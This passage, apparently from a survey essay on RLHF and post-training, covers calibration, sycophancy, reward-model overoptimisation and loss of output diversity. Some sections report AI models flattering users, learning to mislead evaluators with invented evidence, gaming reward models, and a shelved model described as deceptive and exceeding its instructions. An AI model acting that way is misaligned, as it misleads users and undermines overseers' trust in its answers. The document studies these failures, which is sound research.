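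Raters may add to the problem by preferring answers that sound certain. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they mark down refusals and admissions of doubt, which teaches models to assert things by default. The paper does not measure this effect, and InstructGPT's excessive hedging is a partial counterexample. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It found that reward models tended to score answers higher when they came with a statement of high confidence, regardless of quality.

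Asking a model how confident it is can recover some of the lost information. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude state their confidence as part of the answer. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often cutting the calibration error by about half. However, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that models were overconfident, mostly giving figures between 80 and 100 per cent in multiples of five.

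A developer with access to the probabilities can correct them without retraining the model. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated at first, but that computing its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. In the example above, that temperature would lower A's 92 per cent to about 72, which is closer to the true 60. The developer can use the adjusted figure as a confidence estimate and still generate text at the normal temperature. Leng and colleagues instead changed the training to correct the reward's bias toward confident answers, which reduced calibration error without much loss of performance. Developers therefore seem able to repair the damage to calibration, but a user who sees only the text of an answer benefits only if they do.

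### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user says or implies even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the raters' choices to the finished model.

Reinforcement learning can turn labellers' mild preference for agreement into a model's usual behaviour. Suppose labellers compare answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it, and choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the agreeing answer a reward about half a point higher. If the model agreed with such users 30 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, training with β = 0.5 raises that to 54 per cent. With β = 0.25, which penalises departures from the original model less, it rises to 76 per cent.

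When the training pressure is weak, the change in the rate of agreement is roughly the covariance between agreement and reward, divided by β. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 21 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 24. Knowledge protects a model because the product of the first two factors, its initial rates of agreeing and not agreeing, is small when it rarely agrees with a false belief. If the model had initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same reward would have raised the rate to just under 3 per cent.

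The reward depends on the log-odds of each choice, so the strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs of answers, 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, and in the tenth, 99 per cent prefer the one that corrects the user. Raters favour agreement overall, but the average reward slightly favours correction. Raters who firmly reject a few dangerous endorsements can therefore offset a lot of mild flattery on average. This protection can fail under strong optimisation, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

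Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score sycophantic answers above corrections. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average reward and decreased on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version. Human feedback does not have to produce sycophancy, since corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but it raised the overall rate in these experiments.

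OpenAI had already released a model with this fault. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

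The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It called this a likely contribution but published no experiment isolating it.

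OpenAI's checks before the launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. It later called that the wrong decision and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even when user tests looked good.

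The ratings came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because a user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent labeller may not. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. If it is correct, feedback from a product's own users is a riskier training signal than the hired labellers' rankings used to train InstructGPT.

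Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of half a point would return the model to its original 30 per cent while changing as little else as possible. They prove that this is the smallest sufficient correction, but they did not train a model with it. Earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N selection. To apply the penalty, a developer needs software that recognises both a false belief and an endorsement of it, and a model in training may learn to exploit that software's mistakes too.

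### Too much optimisation of the reward model

Rewarding flattery is one error a reward model can make. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training exploits a reward model's errors in general. Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, known as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

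The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The gold scores followed these curves, in which a and b are constants that depend on the proxy:

Best-of-N: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. By the same calculation, quality under reinforcement learning returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. This decline is slower, but a developer who watched only the proxy's score would see steady improvement throughout. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results well when they extended the experiment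 to 60,000.

The decline in answer quality suggests that the reward model makes systematic errors, such as misjudging unusual answers that the chat model rarely wrote before training. If the reward model's scores were the true scores plus ordinary random error, optimisation would give smaller gains than those scores predicted, but it would not make answers worse.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The gold model is also only a model of human taste, so the experiment shows how a proxy departs from its labeller, but not how far the labeller departs from the truth.

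Answer quality can also decline under too much optimization when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length, a feature that preference training often exploits, did not prevent the decline and may have worsened it.

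More recent work estimates how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes what the data could teach, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The returns to extra data are poor. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 40 per cent.

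The derivation assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, which is not true of real answers. Even so, the formula explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Over-optimisation is thus fairly well understood as a statistical problem, and developers can limit it by stopping training earlier, collecting more data or combining several reward models. These remedies do not help if the people or models supplying the labels are mistaken.

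### Answers that convince raters without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that case with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers took models with about 7 billion parameters that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and compared them before and after reinforcement learning.

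Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but evaluators approved of them more often. They also became worse at spotting the wrong ones:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
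| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were as careful as before, spending as long on the trained models' answers as on the untrained models', and slightly longer in programming. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which was easy to catch. The trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, incorrect programs became harder to read but more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The programming result is closer to RLVR with a weak checker than to RLHF, because the reward came from running two easy tests.

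Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since raised serious objections to the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens during training. They estimate that this made 86 to 88 per cent of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text, so the model being trained often had no way to find the right answer. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could judge whether an argument sounded good but could not check it.

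Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model, but restored the passages, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they don't know how convincing the retrained model's remaining errors would be.

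Wen's team replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. That is true of some rating work, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard RLHF without mentioning the missing information. The experiment is best read as evidence about training with a judge who cannot check the answer, where models can learn to persuade people without learning to be right. It gives little idea of how often this happens when the judge has the relevant text, and the re-run suggests that accuracy can then improve a great deal. In the team's own control experiment, rewarding actual correctness also improved accuracy, and the model misled evaluators far less often.

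*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a milder form of the same problem, using a different measure. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means using true statements to give a false impression, so it can pass a fact-check.

### Changes between versions

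Post-training can also make a model less dependable over time. A company that builds software on a model tests its prompts against the current version. If the developer later retrains the model but keeps the product name, the same prompts may produce different behaviour.

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

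Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the first prime test was prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent without doing any mathematics. The June version had mostly switched to answering no. Its programs failed largely because it put formatting marks around the code, which a person would have ignored.

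Chen and colleagues then revised the study. With equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy fell from 84 per cent for the March version to 51 per cent for the June version, about the same as guessing. This was partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. When the researchers removed the extra formatting, the June version's programs worked more often than the March version's.

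The criticism is correct about ability, but a company whose software expected only code still found that it stopped working. For that customer, the June model was less reliable even though it was better at programming. The study also cannot show that RLHF caused the change, because OpenAI did not publish what it had altered between the two versions. Developers can reduce the problem by letting customers stay on a specific dated version until they withdraw it.

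Such changes are routine. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, all of which used new post-training and focused on personality and helpfulness. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Afterwards it concluded that no launch is small and promised to explain even minor updates. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A mistake in training that default reaches all of them within days.

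On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short of the company's safety standard. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

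Deception and overreach are failures of reliability, and they appeared in a model that OpenAI expected to be more capable than its predecessor. But the public reports do not attribute them to RLHF. A model built for long independent tasks may also go through a lot of RLVR, and a badly specified check can reward cheating without any human rater.

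## How much variety do trained models lose?

A reader can't tell from one answer whether a model's answers are all alike, so researchers give the model the same prompt repeatedly and measure how much its answers differ. Several measures are in common use, and they disagree often enough that the choice can change the conclusion.

### Measuring variety

Suppose a chatbot gives four answers to someone who is thinking of buying a house:

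1. You should buy the house now.
2. You should not buy the house now.
3. Purchasing this property today is wise.
4. Compare your rent with a mortgage first.

The simplest score is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. Answers 1 and 2 contain 13 words in total, seven of them distinct, so they score 0.54 for single words. Answers 1 and 3 share no words and score 1, the maximum, although they give the same advice.

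Another score uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, average it over all pairs and subtract the average from 1. A score for contradiction uses a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers count as more diverse if they contradict each other more often and imply each other less often.

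| Pair of answers | Distinct words | Embedding distance | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (opposite advice, same words) | 0.54 | Low | High |
| 1 and 3 (same advice, different words) | 1 | Low | Low |
| 1 and 4 (different advice, no conflict) | 1 | Higher | Middling |

The word scores here are exact, while the other entries are what such models would usually give.

The Vendi score turns any measure of similarity into an effective number of different answers. To compute it, researchers fill a grid with the similarities between all n answers, divide every entry by n, find the eigenvalues λ of the result and calculate

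exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Four identical answers score 1, and four answers with nothing in common score 4. If an embedding model treated answers 1 to 3 as identical and answer 4 as unrelated, the set would score 1.75. A measure sensitive to contradiction might group only answers 1 and 3, for a score of 2.83. A word count that grouped only answers 1 and 2 would produce the same score, even though those two answers give opposite advice.

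These scores only partly match human judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of meaning. Using the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. Embeddings had a correlation of only 0.14 with ratings of form, for which annotators mostly noticed lists, headings and length.

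*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) notes that length also distorts embeddings, because longer texts tend to get similar embeddings whatever their content. Writing quality may distort human ratings of diversity. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), evaluators scored sets of five stories for quality and diversity, and the researchers suspected that badly written sets got low diversity scores even when the stories differed.

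A diversity score also needs a baseline. Researchers who measure the same model before and after a stage of training can attribute the difference to that stage. Comparing finished assistants with people can show that the assistants' answers vary little, but not that training reduced the variety, because the base model's answers might have been no more varied.

### Summaries before and after RLHF

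Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models before and after RLHF. They used Meta's LLaMA 7B and five sizes of OPT, an older Meta family, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. For each model, they compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-n selection, which usually chose from 16 answers by the SFT model.

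The first part of the study tested how well each method worked on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on other Reddit posts and on news articles, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a reference. Best-of-16 scored highest on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three scored lower on news articles by about the same amount, so RLHF beat SFT there mainly because it was already better on Reddit posts.

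Among instruction-following models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, RLHF performed better than best-of-16 and SFT. On a moderately unfamiliar set of instructions, all three maintained their performance against the reference answers equally well. On a harder set, where each request contained several linked steps, RLHF's performance dropped much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why RLHF models do well with the public, whose requests often differ from the training data.

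To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They compared the 16 summaries of each post with one another, then did the same for a set containing one summary of each post. Higher scores mean more variety. Results for the largest OPT model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, show the difference between the two tests.

| Score | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
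|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06 for distinct n-grams, so after RLHF the model was writing almost the same summary every time. This is a drastic loss of variety, but it may do little harm in summarization, since most readers want one good summary of a post.

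It would be more worrying if a model wrote in one style about everything, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of different posts were as varied after RLHF as before. For the smallest OPT model, the embedding distance between such summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.63, and LLaMA's summaries became slightly less varied in both words and embeddings. Kirk and colleagues regard this as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF can make answers to different prompts more similar in style. Best-of-16 used the same kind of reward model but did not have this effect on LLaMA, so the reward model alone cannot account for it.

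The loss also depended on how diversity was scored. LLaMA's summaries of a single post became much less varied when scored by their words and embeddings, but not when scored by how often they contradicted one another. For instruction following, early tests found no meaningful difference in diversity between the methods. The researchers suspected that their scores suited short texts and that the RLHF models' longer answers confounded the comparison. The study therefore demonstrates the loss only for summaries. It also uses the SFT model as its baseline, so it doesn't count any variety lost earlier.

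Kirk and colleagues tried four values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, between 0.01 and 1. Higher values produced less variety in the summaries of each post and generally worse summaries, although a stronger penalty might be expected to preserve more of the SFT model's variety.

### Random numbers, games and poems

On tasks that require unpredictability, a loss of variety is itself a failure. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the base version of Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions on several such tasks. Three came from successive stages of Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO and RLVR). The fourth was Meta's own Llama Instruct, which was trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which selects good answers for further training. None of the four went through RLHF as OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT, so the study is about post-training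 more broadly.

The simplest task was to pick a whole number from 0 to 10 at random. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. An even spread would give each number about 9 per cent of the answers, but Llama Instruct chose 7 most of the time. The post-trained models generally deviated from an even spread around ten or more times as much as the base model, with the SFT version deviating least. The base model also slightly favoured 7, as people do when they try to be random, so post-training seems to have magnified an existing bias.

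A higher temperature did not undo the change. West and Potts raised it for the 8-billion-parameter models until each post-trained version's next-token predictions were at least as uncertain as the base model's. The numbers these versions generated were still more lopsided than the base model's, apparently because much of the extra randomness produced invalid answers.

When writing ten numbers in a row, all three Tülu versions with 70 billion parameters used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 attempts, yet every post-trained model most often produced sequences with no repeats. The base model most often produced three repeats, as a random process does. Using the numbers evenly is therefore poor evidence of randomness, and some of the apparent variety within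 a single answer may follow a fixed pattern.

The games penalize predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent with access to the model's move probabilities always played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the most likely hiding place. The net score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Player (70 billion parameters) | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
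|---|---|---|
| Ideal random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model was the least exploitable in both games. SFT made Tülu slightly more exploitable in rock-paper-scissors and much more exploitable in hide-and-seek, and DPO increased exploitability further in both. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. A human opponent who couldn't see the models' probabilities could not exploit them as thoroughly, and a developer who needs random moves can call a random-number generator. The games are more useful as a clean measure of variety, because game theory specifies how varied the answers should be.

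Creative writing has no such standard, so West and Potts had annotators compare poems in pairs. The poems were four lines long, with five from each of three 70-billion-parameter models on each of four topics. A base-model poem was judged the most original on all four topics. On no topic was a base-model poem judged the most pleasant, and on only one was it the overall favorite. Across the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If people choose training examples in the same way, they will reward pleasantness much more than originality.

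The contest covered only four topics, and the originality of one poem is different from variety across a set of poems. But the published examples do show repetition. All five of Llama Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly". Of its five poems about coffee, three begin "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two begin "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model's five coffee poems have five different first lines, though not all of them are good.

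### Differences between simulated people

When researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants in surveys and experiments, the source of the variation in answers matters as well as the amount. A group asked for the colour of jealousy may give mixed answers because each person wavers between green and yellow, or because some people always choose green and others always choose red. The people in the group disagree with each other only in the second case.

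Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate the variation between people from the variation between one person's repeated answers. They had each model simulate 150 people, each of whom twice chose a colour for each of 199 words. Their score compares the two kinds of variation and is zero when they are equal. Human participants in an earlier experiment scored 15.82. Every model scored far lower, and versions with preference training scored about half a point lower on average than those without it.

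In the other task, people and language models chose which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. A statistical model used these choices to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each item. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for language models by about 0.08. The language models also failed to reproduce people's greater disagreement about politicians than about animals.

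In both tasks, the effect of preference training was small compared with the gap between the models and humans, and most models without preference training also fell short of the human results. Choosing a model from before that stage would therefore make a simulated population only a little more realistic. Raising the temperature or changing the persona in the prompt did not close the gap either.

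The study began with five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Only one pair, Llama 2 and its chat version, tested RLHF with human preferences, and the researchers had to drop it because the base model gave so many invalid answers. The remaining comparisons all involve AI feedback, mostly with DPO. They are good evidence that preference training can reduce this kind of diversity in small models, but they do not test human feedback.

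### Finished assistants and the "hivemind"

Studies of finished assistants cover newer and larger models but can't establish what caused the result. The best known, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reports that a single model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers. In its main example, the researchers asked 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

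Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They used an AI model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. The effective number of comparisons, computed from their shares in the same way as the Vendi score, was 6.2.

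That figure overstates the models' variety, because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, rivers made up 85 per cent and the effective number fell to 1.9. In data that Jiang's team shared from 43 open models, rivers appeared in 90 per cent of answers. Answers to this prompt were heavily concentrated, although the description of two clusters was wrong. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor guide to the typical topic.

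*Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to this baseline because two answers about time, for example, will be similar just because they share a subject. They measured answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs passed 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* had used as a sign of convergence. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction, but the raw similarity scores exaggerate it.

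Neither team collected human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages. In every language, two answers from the same model were more alike on average than answers from two different people. This was also true when the researchers measured only overlapping four-character sequences, so the result does not depend on embeddings. NoveltyBench, an English benchmark published by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues in 2025, counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. All 20 models tested also gave less varied answers than human writers, and larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family.

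Comparing one model with many people is a poor way to judge whether the model is less inventive than an individual writer, since a single person asked the same question 50 times would repeat themselves too. The comparison is appropriate for studying what happens when millions of people who would have written their own answers ask the same model instead.

### Stories by ten models and by people

Stories can be compared on plot as well as wording. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each. They used only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, to stop one writer from influencing the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, then wrote two stories for each prompt.

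Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story came from a model, they chose a different model's story over a human one in 91 per cent of judgements. When the first story came from a person, they still chose the model's story over the other human story 73 per cent of the time, although only 11 comparisons started with a human story.

The researchers then automated the judgement with a method that agreed with annotators 82 per cent of the time, and applied it to about 53,000 comparisons. For most models, a second story by the same model was chosen over the alternative in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for a second human story.

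Human stories resemble models' stories more than they resemble each other. The leading models seem to write near the centre of the range of human stories, much as points spread around a circle are, on average, farther from one another than from its centre. Each model's story is a plausible human story, so a reader who sees only one would have no reason to suspect a lack of variety. Models also repeat details. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found that 11 words turned up in 88 per cent of 20,000 stories from four models.

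Thennal D K and Hatzel included three post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, and the SFT version repeated itself least. They left out the base model because its stories were incoherent and ran over the word limit, so their study doesn't measure how much variety the model had before post-training. More generally, a base model's answers may differ from one another partly because many of them are bad, which makes their variety hard to interpret.

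### Similar ideas in different words

The claim that different models are becoming the same has weaker support than the claim that each model repeats itself. Qiu and colleagues measured both with 25 scores covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts. For every score they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

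where D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model, D_inter is the distance between answers from different models, and D_random is the distance between answers picked from the whole collection. If N is 1, switching to another model changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If N is 0, two models' answers to one prompt differ as much as a random pair.

Embedding similarity gave an N of 0.91, the highest score and close to complete agreement. Two measures of overlap in wording gave 0.34 and 0.51. Models differed most in how they opened and closed their answers, with values of 0.12 and 0.10. A user who tries a second assistant will therefore tend to get similar content with noticeably different wording, openings and closings. Researchers who relied on embeddings alone would miss these differences.

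Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Among the scores that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed each model's answers becoming more alike, while 14 of 21 showed different models becoming less alike. The results for meaning were mixed, with the embedding distance between models falling by 10 per cent and the distance based on matching individual sentences rising by nearly 10 per cent. The models may be converging on broad themes while differing more in the specific points they make.

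This is good evidence against the idea that different models are becoming more alike. But repetition within each model increased, so someone who wants fresh answers from one assistant is no better off. The trend could have several causes, because model sizes and designs changed along with the training. The study used smaller or cheaper models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

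### What the scores leave out

These scores measure how much answers differ, but they don't identify which ones have disappeared. Suppose two models each give two equally common answers to a question about tax. One model argues for and against a wealth tax, while the other argues for a small tax increase and a large one. Both have an effective number of 2, even though the second model has lost one side of the argument.

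Rare views are especially easy to lose unnoticed. If 99 per cent of a model's answers express one view and 1 per cent express another, the effective number is 1.06, and removing the minority view lowers it only to 1. Small samples make the loss even harder to detect. With 16 answers per prompt, as in Kirk and colleagues' study, a view with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one answer would be absent from about 85 per cent of the sets even before training.

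To find out which views a trained model has lost, researchers have to list the possible views and label the answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with metaphors for time. They also have to decide how common each view should be. Nobody can say how common each metaphor for time should be, but for many political questions, opinion surveys can provide both a list of views and the share of people who hold each one.

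## Why does optimising for preferred answers narrow a model?

Reinforcement learning makes the highest-reward answers more likely, and because probabilities sum to one, other answers must become less likely. In RLHF, the KL penalty limits this shift, though it can be weak. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a difference in reward that raters would barely notice can leave a model giving one answer where it used to give several. Raters' habits and the training process can narrow the model further.

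### The exact solution of the RLHF objective

The calibration example relied on the exact solution of the RLHF objective, expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a given prompt, the best possible model gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers. Researchers have known this solution for years, and DPO relies on it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives

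r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

With this expression in place of the reward, the reference probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Nothing the model does can change β log Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* scores higher than any other distribution. RLHF therefore has a definite target. A real chatbot has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z, but Z cancels in a comparison of two answers:

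π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

The ratio between the probabilities of two answers depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. Only the reward divided by β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Suppose a chatbot has only three jokes about coffee. Before RLHF, it tells a pun 50 per cent of the time, a riddle 30 per cent and an anecdote 20 per cent. The reward model scores the pun 1.0, the riddle 0.9 and the anecdote 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means raters would choose the pun over the riddle in about 52.5 per cent of comparisons, so they have almost no preference between the two.

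With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e¹⁰, e⁹ and e⁸. Relative to the pun's probability, the riddle's falls to 37 per cent of what it was and the anecdote's to 14 per cent. The table shows the rescaled probabilities and the effective number of jokes, calculated in the same way as for the metaphors about time.

| | Pun | Riddle | Anecdote | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
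| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Best model, β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Best model, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| Best model, β = 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 1.03 |

If a user asked the reference model for a joke five times, all five would be the pun in about 3 per cent of cases. With β = 0.1, the figure is 30 per cent, and with β = 0.02 it is 98 per cent. The average reward rises only from 0.93 to just under 1, so the chatbot has lost nearly all its variety for an improvement that raters could hardly detect. The reward model could also easily be wrong by 0.1, in which case the chatbot would be favouring the pun because of an error.

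### Collapse as the target of training

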